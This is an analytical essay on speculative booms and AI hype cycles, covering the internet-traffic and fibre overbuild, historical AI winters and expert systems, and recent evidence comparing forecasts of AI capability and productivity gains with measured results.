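Share prices fell furthest where investors believed this story most strongly. An index of 400 dot-com shares rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then fell 80% in nine months.

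### Fibre and the hundred-day claim

Dot-coms mostly spent their money on staff and advertising. The physical construction took place in telecommunications, a larger part of the economy. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened local telephone service to competition just as fibre-optic and mobile technology were improving quickly. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They say the boom and bust make sense only in light of these changes, which made market forecasts highly uncertain and ultimately highly inaccurate.

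The most influential forecast was based on a claim about how fast internet traffic was growing. In 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce stated that it "has been doubling every 100 days". Reed Hundt, a former head of the American telecoms regulator, wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratories, looked for the measurements behind these statements and concluded in *Internet growth* that traffic was doubling about once a year. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange, a hub where networks connect, said that traffic there doubled every hundred days or so, but the exchange's own statistics showed that it took more than 200 days.

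A doubling every year is very fast, and the gap may not sound like much. Compounding makes it enormous.

| Years ahead | Growth at one doubling per 100 days | Growth at one doubling per year | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13-fold | 2-fold | 6 times |
| 2 | 158-fold | 4-fold | 39 times |
| 3 | 1,980-fold | 8-fold | 250 times |
| 4 | 24,800-fold | 16-fold | 1,550 times |

The claim had been true for a while. In *Bytes and bits* (2002), Odlyzko estimated that traffic on the main American networks rose from 16.3 terabytes in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, about 92-fold, or a doubling every 112 days. Growth then slowed to about one doubling a year. Traffic rose from between 2,500 and 4,000 terabytes in December 1997 to between 40,000 and 70,000 four years later, about 16 times as much. People kept quoting the old rate, simply assuming that it had continued. Unlike investors'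 hopes for eToys, that assumption could have been checked by anyone with access to a network's records.

Telecoms companies built networks for the traffic they had heard about. Charles Gerena (2003), in *Beyond the Turmoil*, quotes a consultant in Washington who remembers each company laying fibre next to what another had laid the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging. Odlyzko estimates that America's new long-distance fibre networks cost around $100 billion, and that European mobile companies spent a similar amount at auction on licences for third-generation services.

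A company could also fail with a good demand forecast. In a post to the mailing list of NANOG, a group for network engineers, Odlyzko described an undersea-cable company, apparently Global Crossing, that he had learned about as a consultant on lawsuits after the crash. Its business plan assumed that demand would double each year, which was about right. The plan also assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special fibre, the cable-laying ships and the permits. Rivals did get them, and the competition ruined the company. Many of those rivals had entered the market because they believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days.

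Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom, a much larger carrier that had hidden billions of dollars of costs, followed in July. Most of the new fibre lay unused. In *Seeing Double* (2025), John O'Trakoun, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, says the result was tremendous overcapacity in the short run, but that demand eventually caught up and the investment did not go to waste.

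If traffic doubles every year, a network with 16 times the capacity it needs will be full in four years. That is a short wait for a country, but a company that borrowed to build must pay interest throughout it while competitors with equally empty cables cut their prices. In the later paper *Internet Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko found traffic still growing at close to the same rate, but expected long-distance transmission to remain a commodity, which buyers choose on price alone. The rising traffic therefore did little for the people who had paid for the first cables.

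### Which mistakes did investors make?

Few investors in these booms were wrong about whether the technology worked or whether people would want it. Forecasts often underestimated demand. Odlyzko cites a McKinsey study for AT&T in the early 1980s that predicted 800,000 American mobile phone subscribers by 2000, when there were in fact more than 100 million.

People did misjudge the railways' side effects. Railways increased the demand for horses, because passengers and goods still had to get to the station. Both opponents and supporters had expected fewer horses. Opponents said that trains would ruin horse breeding, while supporters welcomed the extra farmland. Neither side's investments depended much on this prediction.

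Being early was far more expensive. In about 1850, railway investors expected the network and revenue that their grandchildren eventually had, while fibre investors were early by a few years. Even if investors forecast the amount correctly, income that arrives 20 years late is worth only 38% of what it would have been worth on time, at a required return of 5%. Most shareholders could not wait 20 years. Judging a forecast only by whether it eventually came true ignores these losses.

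Many investors in the internet boom predicted correctly how people would use the internet but chose the wrong companies. Investors in eToys, for example, were right that people would buy toys online, but people now buy them from other companies. In February 2000 investors valued each Yahoo customer at three times as much as each Amazon customer because they expected advertising to be more profitable than shopping. This was reasonable, and online advertising became an enormous business, but Google got most of it. Yahoo had considered search so unimportant that it paid others to run it, and after the crash few people expected much from online advertising. Google's founders had argued in a 1998 paper that search engines funded by advertising would be biased against their users. If even they could not yet see where the profits would come from, ordinary shareholders were unlikely to.

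Avoiding each of these mistakes required different evidence. Someone buying RCA shares in 1929 needed to compare the price with plausible future income. Someone buying shares in fibre companies in 1999 needed to know how fast traffic was really growing and how many rivals were laying cable. People argued most about whether the technology would change the world, but knowing the answer would not have helped either buyer.

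### Do booms pay for useful things?

Some economists regard the losses as a necessary part of progress. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez argues that with each major technology, speculators pour money into new infrastructure, a crash follows, and then, over a longer period, people across the rest of the economy learn to use what was built. On her account, the crash makes the railways or cables cheap enough to be useful.

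Morck makes a similar argument about research. A company that invents something keeps only part of the benefit, since competitors copy it and customers gain more than they pay. He puts companies' return on their research at 10% to 20%, and society's return at well over 40%. Companies therefore skip many projects that would be worthwhile for society but whose return to the company is too low. He cites an estimate that the best level of research spending would be two to four times the actual level. Governments can try to fill the gap with patents and subsidies, but established companies lobby to shape these in their own favour. A mania fills it by accident, as thousands of overexcited people finance projects that a careful investor would refuse.

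The argument is right that users gained while shareholders lost. Odlyzko writes in another paper that it is easy to argue that the railway mania benefited the British economy as a whole, and at its height the companies employed a construction force about twice the size of the British Army. But Morck's high returns are averages for research, and a boom funds additional projects, which can be worth less. The tenth trench down a Washington street has far less social value than the first. In a chart Morck reproduces, the social return on research by American listed companies falls from the mid-1990s, as the internet bubble grew, although it stays above 40%. He interprets the fall as the result of a surge of money going to steadily less valuable projects.

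Companies also build in the wrong places during booms. The historian Mark Casson has argued that railway companies duplicated one another's lines and that a better-planned network could have served Britain more efficiently. Odlyzko (2016) accepts that the process was wasteful, but thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have done worse, because the planners would have shared the same mistaken ideas about economic growth. This argument compares the mania only with central planning. It doesn't address partial government funding, which other countries used to build their railways.

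A crash can also hold a technology back, as the collapse of electric lighting shares did in London. The people who pay for whatever useful things a crash leaves behind seldom chose to do so. Charlotte Brontë had the income from *Jane Eyre* and could accept her losses calmly, but she wrote that very many others had been "deprived almost of their daily bread".

Morck acknowledges these costs. He compares manias to the flooding of the Nile, which fed Egypt and wrecked property every year, and thinks countries should learn to live with manias by keeping banks out and softening the losses of ordinary investors. Whether a boom does more good than harm depends heavily on who financed it. Losses on shares make shareholders poorer, but when borrowers can't repay, their lenders also get into trouble and stop lending to businesses that had nothing to do with the boom.

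## Did earlier waves of interest in AI follow the curve?

Shareholders bore most of the losses in the railway, radio and internet crashes. Government agencies paid for most early AI, so its slumps hurt research budgets and reputations more than share prices. Researchers call such a slump, in which funding and interest fall sharply, an AI winter. The usual account has one winter in the 1970s and another that began in the late 1980s. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, writes that AI's booms "have always been followed by busts".

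### Four forecasts for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world already had machines that think, learn and create. He and his colleague Allen Newell had helped to write a program that found proofs in logic. Simon and Newell published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). It forecast that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired. It also forecast that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints these forecasts.

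None of the four ten-year forecasts had clearly come true by November 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the forecast rather than ten. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, and AI systems have since proved far more important theorems. The value of computer music is a matter of taste, so nobody can say when that forecast came true, if it has. The psychology forecast failed, although computer models became useful in the field.

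The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within months that such claims were "not scientific writing". Garvey argues that they still persuaded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Defense Department set up in 1958, to fund AI generously. That is hard to establish because ARPA paid for many kinds of computing research at the time, and AI's share of military computing money was small.

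### Machine translation and ALPAC

Machine translation lost its funding first. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating a few carefully chosen Russian sentences. The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation supported the field for about a decade, then asked for an independent review. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) published that review as *Language and Machines* (1966).

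ALPAC found no useful machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. *ALPAC*, by the machine translation historian John Hutchins (1996), reviews the committee's evidence. The US Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and produce the text, while outside translators took at least 65. Readers took about twice as long to read uncorrected machine output as a good human translation. Because the extra time cost money for every reader, ALPAC calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

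ALPAC also found that the government hardly needed machine translation. One agency had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 a month. A better system would have faced the same objection, so exaggerated hopes for the technology explain only part of the verdict. The committee considered only American officials and scientists who needed to read Russian texts, and ignored businesses that might want other languages.

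ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is more accurate, since the total included computer equipment and unrelated linguistics. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the basic study of language with computers, which was more than the government had been spending each year on translation. Science officials forwarded his figure because they feared people would read the report as a reason to stop funding both fields.

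Readers of the ALPAC report mostly concluded that machine translation was hopeless. Substantial American government funding stopped for about twenty years, although a project at the University of Texas lasted until 1975 and resumed in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. The report deepened a decline that had already begun, as four well-known projects had lost their funding or closed between 1962 and 1964. The field revived in the 1980s, and free translation on the web later brought it to the general public.

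### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician who worked on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill (1973) reported that researchers had entered the field around 1950 and 1960 with hopes that were "very far from having been realised in 1972". He approved of work on industrial automation and of computer models of the brain and mind, but was much harsher about research meant to join the two, such as building general-purpose robots.

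Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. Suppose a program solving a puzzle has 10 choices at each move. Looking 5 moves ahead means checking 100,000 sequences, and 10 moves ahead means 10 billion. A computer ten times as fast can look only one move further in the same time. Programs that worked on toy problems therefore failed on larger ones. He found that successful programs relied on detailed human knowledge of one subject.

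In 1972, after two decades of disappointment in AI, some scientists were still writing to James Lighthill that an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

Lighthill was less of an independent outsider than he seemed. Agar's *What is science for* (2020) uses archival evidence to show that the Council had steered him beforehand. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) links this to the Council's worries about cost. Researchers in Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer, and their best-known leader, Donald Michie, had many critics. Agar also shows that Lighthill had long believed that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he would probably have disliked general robotics even without prompting.

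British confidence in AI stayed low for almost a decade. In 1982 the same Council, under a new name, made plans for AI that became part of the Alvey programme, a national computing project. The same year, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI flourish in Edinburgh once Michie no longer had a central role.

### Was there a first winter?

American funding was also falling in the early 1970s. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, remembered ARPA cutting some contracts worth $2 million a year "to almost nothing". He blamed the way researchers applied for money. Those who had promised too much in one proposal felt unable to promise less in the next, he said, "so they promised more."

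The computing historian Thomas Haigh doubts that this amounted to a general winter. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column in Communications of the ACM, he cites membership figures for the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. It grew about 23% a year during what most accounts treat as the worst of the slump, slightly faster than in the four years before. The term "artificial intelligence" also became more common through the 1970s in a large collection of English books.

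Joining a society costs little, so these membership figures are weak evidence about funding. Haigh explains why the 1970s felt so bad to the people who wrote the histories. ARPA had given large sums to a few laboratories, chiefly at MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or specific deliverables. When ARPA became stricter, those laboratories suffered most, and their staff and graduates wrote most of the memoirs, while more universities elsewhere were taking up AI.

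Haigh also doubts the usual explanations. It is unclear whether Lighthill's attack on one British laboratory had much effect abroad. During the Vietnam War, the US Congress worried that the armed forces had too much influence over universities and barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. That rule would have hurt AI laboratories even if they had never made exaggerated claims.

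### Expert systems

The next boom was in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with specialists. They were based on the lesson that intelligence needs knowledge of a subject. One rule for a computer maker might be to add a cabinet if the customer orders a third disk drive and the existing cabinet is full. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a former student of Simon's, said a program with a few hundred good rules could match a professional's decisions.

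The best-known expert system, XCON, configured computers for the manufacturer DEC. It started with 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Companies hurried to copy it. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the language most AI researchers programmed in.

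Governments joined in because of Japan, whose trade ministry announced in 1981 the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for new computers and AI software. Feigenbaum praised the project in Tokyo, then toured American universities warning about it. In a 1983 book, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck suggested that the United States could become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". Garvey thinks Feigenbaum had found a substitute for the promises ARPA no longer believed, since a rival's success could frighten politicians into paying for the same research.

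The public programmes that followed were mostly larger than the Japanese one. The first three columns come from Garvey, except for Alvey's length.

| Programme | Budget | Length | Budget per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | $500 million | 10 years | $50 million |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | $1 billion | 10 years | $100 million |
| Alvey (United Kingdom) | $500 million | 5 years | $100 million |
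| ESPRIT (European Community) | $1.5 billion | 5 years | $300 million |

These budgets covered computing in general, so only part of the money went to AI. Even so, the project that caused the alarm had the smallest yearly budget, and according to Garvey it had no plans for commercial products.

### Why the market collapsed

In 1984 Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, described a worst case to a conference of AI researchers, though he thought it unlikely. Within five years, the American and Japanese programmes would fail, every start-up would close, and researchers would rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. He said some people called this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

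Earlier waves of interest in AI followed much of the curve, although the causes differed. Wikipedia dates the collapse of the Lisp machine market to 1987. By then, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could do the same work for much less money, and their far larger sales funded faster improvement. A company could therefore stop buying Lisp machines while remaining enthusiastic about AI.

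Expert systems themselves were expensive to maintain. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems and their rules. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would have cost about $9 million a year, well below the $40 million in claimed savings. XCON probably paid for itself, but DEC sold large numbers of complicated machines, and firms with fewer decisions to automate had to hire similar specialists. Senator adds that the programs became unreliable outside their rules, couldn't learn, and often automated only a small part of a job, such as diagnosis, which takes up little of a doctor's time.

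At the end of 1987 the US Defense Department's agency, by then called DARPA, gave up its flagship effort to build a self-driving land vehicle. Its projects had fallen short, and the government was cutting budgets. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* quotes a July 1990 Wall Street Journal headline about slow growth and big cutbacks in the AI industry.

Even this winter varied by country. AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh estimates that the slump in the United States and Britain lasted about two decades, until deep learning, which trains large networks of simulated neurons on data, took off in the 2010s.

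On Gartner's curve, the technology that falls into the trough is the one that climbs out, but AI's recovery came from a different technology. Expert systems never regained their standing, though database companies such as Oracle built rule-processing into their products. The neural networks that replaced them had been so unfashionable in the 1980s that a leading AI textbook dismissed them in two sentences. A chart of "AI" would show a fall and a recovery because it combines the two technologies.

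### Self-driving cars and Watson

There have been two waves of optimism about self-driving cars. DARPA's vehicle project, which was later abandoned, had also supported work at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1995, researchers there crossed the United States in a car that steered itself for about 98% of the way. Automating the remaining 2% proved very hard, because a car without a driver has to handle every rare event on the road.

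Companies made much larger promises in the 2010s. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford said it would have cars with no steering wheel carrying paying passengers by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

All of these deadlines passed. Ford and its partner Volkswagen closed their self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. In 2023, a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended Cruise's permit. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

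Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. By early 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. Chinese companies, including Baidu, also run driverless taxis. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Robotaxis are now an ordinary way to travel in some cities, but they still provide a small fraction of all taxi rides.

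Waymo's valuation has followed Gartner's curve more closely than anything in the earlier waves. Analysts at Morgan Stanley valued it at $175 billion in 2018 and $105 billion in 2019. Outside investors reportedly bought in at about $30 billion in 2020, and at $126 billion in February 2026. The first two figures are analysts' estimates and the last two come from investments, so part of the drop may reflect the change in method. Brin was right about the technology but a few years early. Ford's shareholders did not benefit, because Argo closed before the market developed.

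IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM soon presented it as an adviser for doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project for cancer treatment and shelved it without using it on patients, according to a university audit. IBM spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies and sold most of that business in 2022, reportedly for around $1 billion.

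IBM showed that Watson could answer quiz questions, then sold it to help doctors treat cancer patients. A quiz question has one short answer that is usually somewhere in print, while a cancer patient has a messy record, several reasonable treatments and a result that may take years to appear. Large language models now answer medical questions far better than Watson did, and hope for AI advice for doctors has recovered. However, these models use a different method, other companies built most of them, and IBM has not recovered its investment.

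No general AI winter followed either disappointment. Money and researchers moved to other kinds of AI, including the language models that people have based most of their forecasts on since 2022.

### What fell each time

Funding for particular approaches fell in every wave, as did the reputations of their promoters. It is much harder to find a slowdown in technical progress. During the supposed first winter, Feigenbaum's group at Stanford developed Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and then reused its reasoning program in other subjects. During the second, researchers improved speech recognition and the training of neural networks. *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh's column on that period, argues that the loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ones.

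Some of this work disappeared from view because researchers started calling it machine learning or pattern recognition, partly to avoid AI's bad reputation. Eve Phillips titled her 1999 MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s *If It Works, It's Not AI*. Measuring an AI winter by counting uses of the term "artificial intelligence" makes it look deeper than it was.

Progress fell far short of forecasts, and funding cuts probably slowed it in places. American machine translation lost years of public support, and nobody can know what that money would have produced. But people who promised human-level machines in 1960 or 1972 also misjudged how fast the technology would improve. The record therefore fits a model in which expectations and funding swing widely while the technology improves slowly and unevenly.

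### Why these cases cannot establish a law

Suppose every AI boom has the same probability p of ending in a bust, and the booms are independent. The chance of three busts in a row is then p³, which is one in eight if p is 50% and about 5% if p is 37%. By the usual 5% standard, three busts in three booms are therefore consistent with any p from about 37% to 100%. Two busts in two booms are consistent with any p from about 22% to 100%.

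Even those figures depend on how many cycles there have been, and people disagree about that. Garvey counts two booms and two busts before the present boom, while Haigh would count one real winter. The third wave hardly qualifies as a cycle, because robotaxis and Watson were two applications within a field that kept growing.

Historians also choose which episodes to write about, and a list of AI winters leaves out the success of relational databases. Haigh notes that computer scientists made overoptimistic forecasts about graphics and databases too, and that the technology eventually surpassed them. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, are the closest comparison to expert systems. Both began as bold ideas that many people doubted, led to impressive university and company prototypes, and reached the market through start-ups at around the same time. Database companies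 prospered, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

The waves were also not independent. The same American agency paid for much of the first two, and Feigenbaum designed his campaign for expert systems around his teachers' failure to deliver what they had promised. Backers' memory of an earlier bust may shorten or prolong a boom, but two cases are too few to show which.

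Senator takes the parallel with expert systems seriously and sees three possible outcomes for the present boom. Disillusionment could cut off funding, expectations could settle gradually, or the technology could justify the excitement, as he thinks the internet eventually did.

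## Have expectations of AI run ahead of what it does?

In earlier waves of interest in AI, researchers and companies promised more than the technology could do by the dates they gave. Since early 2025, most forecasters have instead underestimated what AI models can do. There is less evidence on whether people get as much out of those models as they expect, and it is more mixed.

### Forecasts of capability

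Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they promised a result in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

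The table gives some of the forecasts. Todd made the first two himself, and both were higher than most people's.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
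| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a top unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, was fairly close, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace by Todd's account.

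These misses are less independent than they look. AI progress sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so forecasts from that period came out too low together. Because the misses largely share this one cause, they are weak evidence that the next round of forecasts will also be too low.

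### Exponential growth bias

People may also underestimate a technology that improves at a constant percentage rate, because they tend to underestimate exponential growth in general. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series of numbers such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, presented as yearly pollution readings, and asked them to estimate the value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In many cases, two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

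The error comes from adding instead of multiplying. The last rise in the series was 93. Someone who expects five more rises of that size will answer 613, about 3% of the correct number. Todd describes making a similar mistake with test scores. He had not realized that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12% as intuition suggests.

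This bias works against overshoot, because people who judge growth by feel underestimate an exponential trend for as long as it lasts. People who repeat a growth rate and calculate from it avoid the bias, but the rate may be out of date. Telecoms companies made this mistake when they believed internet traffic was still doubling every hundred days.

### Paid freelance work

High scores on maths and programming problems may not carry over to ordinary work, which seldom comes with a known answer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested AI on 240 whole freelance projects, including architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Most came from professionals on freelance platforms, and each included the original brief, input files and finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the same brief and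 files. Three people then compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would have accepted the agent's version.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. These were mostly small jobs and together made up only 1.2% of the total value. Some of the agents' failures were elementary, such as corrupt or empty files, or eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes.

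About a year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. The best score had doubled four times in just over a year. Two more doublings would take it past 100%, so its growth must soon slow, however much the models improve.

The index measures capability more realistically than an exam does, but it doesn't measure benefit. It leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and it doesn't count the work of checking the results. A client who uses Fable 5.2 for a hundred projects like those in the index gets about 41 acceptable results and has to find out which ones they are.

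### Forecasts that proved too high

Some predictions did run ahead of the technology, and most of the famous ones came from people who run AI companies. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. Only one had come true, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and a much older claim that radiologists would become obsolete.

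Some of these verdicts are debatable, since companies did begin to use agents in 2025 and "join the workforce" has no exact meaning. The forecast about code is easier to check. In February 2026 Claude Code, one of the most popular coding agents, wrote about 4% of the changes that developers saved to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Other tools added to that share, but the industry was still far from 90%.

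The ledger and Todd's scoring are easy to reconcile because they cover different people. The small site that runs the ledger picks the loudest claims, which tend to come from people who expect a lot of AI. Todd scored panels of forecasters, who were more cautious than the chief executives. The executives' forecasts for 2025 were too high, and the panels' forecasts for 2026 were too low.

### Are developers faster with AI?

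AI companies have promised the most immediate benefit in software, and METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has tested that benefit more carefully than most. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on large software projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one.

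Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning researchers had predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues warn against assuming the slowdown applies elsewhere. The developers knew their code unusually well, the projects averaged over a million lines, and reviewers held contributions to a high standard. The estimate was also imprecise: tasks plausibly took anywhere from 2% to 39% longer with AI. Earlier experiments had found gains, including one in which developers with AI finished a simple web server 56% faster, but AI models had probably seen many similar programs in training. Some field studies found increases of 14% to 51%, but in measures such as lines of code,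 which AI can increase without getting more work done.

Developers who had just done the work overestimated the benefit of AI by 39 percentage points, which is the more troubling result for anyone who tracks expectations.

The models improved quickly after that. METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but the range for each estimate included no effect. METR considers the results unreliable because the people who benefit most from AI stayed away. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

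All of this probably makes the measured benefit too small. A reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), also suggests this. It found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot.

Surveys give far higher numbers. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had changed their work. The median worker reported being three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. These answers differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher may use it to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week, even if the dashboard matters little to the project.

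METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. However, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which suggests that they find the tools useful.

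The newest experiment avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving it to every participant. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, some using Claude Opus 4.6 and others the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had a single task whose result a computer could measure, and it didn't test how people would have done without AI. But it suggests that a finding from early 2025 has little bearing on the models of late 2026.

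AI can speed up one activity a lot and still raise overall output only modestly. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of developing software, with the rest going to planning, testing, reviewing and similar work. If coding is 30% of the work and AI doubles its speed, a project that took 100 days takes 85, and the team can produce 18% more. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 70 days and output would rise by 43%, so any larger gain would require AI to speed up the other work too.

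### The 95% figure

In August 2025 newspapers reported that 95% of companies' AI pilots had failed. The number came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group had reviewed about 300 publicly described AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 managers at four industry conferences.

Readers misunderstood the figure, partly because the report had presented it badly. It applied to custom or specialised AI systems. The report found that 60% of organisations had evaluated such a system, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into regular use with a measurable effect. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% that had supposedly failed had never run one. About 40% of organisations had adopted general-purpose chatbots. Many more had employees who used personal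 chatbot accounts for work, and the benefit of this would not show up in company pilot results.

The sample was also small and came from people who happened to attend certain conferences. The test of success looked for returns within about six months, which is short for a system that changes how a company works. The group had a stake in the answer, since it develops ways of connecting AI agents and the report recommended agents that learn as the remedy. The report is reasonable evidence that large companies found it hard to fit specialised AI tools into their work in the first half of 2025, but very weak evidence of how much money AI makes or saves.

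### Benefits across the economy

Better surveys also find small effects so far. In February 2026 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published answers from almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI. More than 80% of firms reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

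Todd also sees no large effect yet on employment or total output, and most forecasters had expected none by now. Part of the reason is that people use AI for only a small share of their work. If they used it for 5.7% of work tasks and it cut the time for those by a third, total working time would fall by 1.9%. American productivity often grows by about that much in an ordinary year, and the saving would have built up over several years, so official statistics would hardly show it.

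Expectations of AI's benefits differ widely between groups. The executives in Bloom's survey expected a modest gain, which AI could easily exceed. Individual developers believed in gains that controlled tests could not confirm. Investors in AI companies are paying for much larger gains than either group reports, and the test of their expectations is the companies' income.

### Why productivity can lag

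Economists have seen an impressive technology alongside flat productivity statistics before. Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in those statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, more than two decades after the first microprocessor.

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David offered an explanation from the history of electric power. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then rose rapidly.

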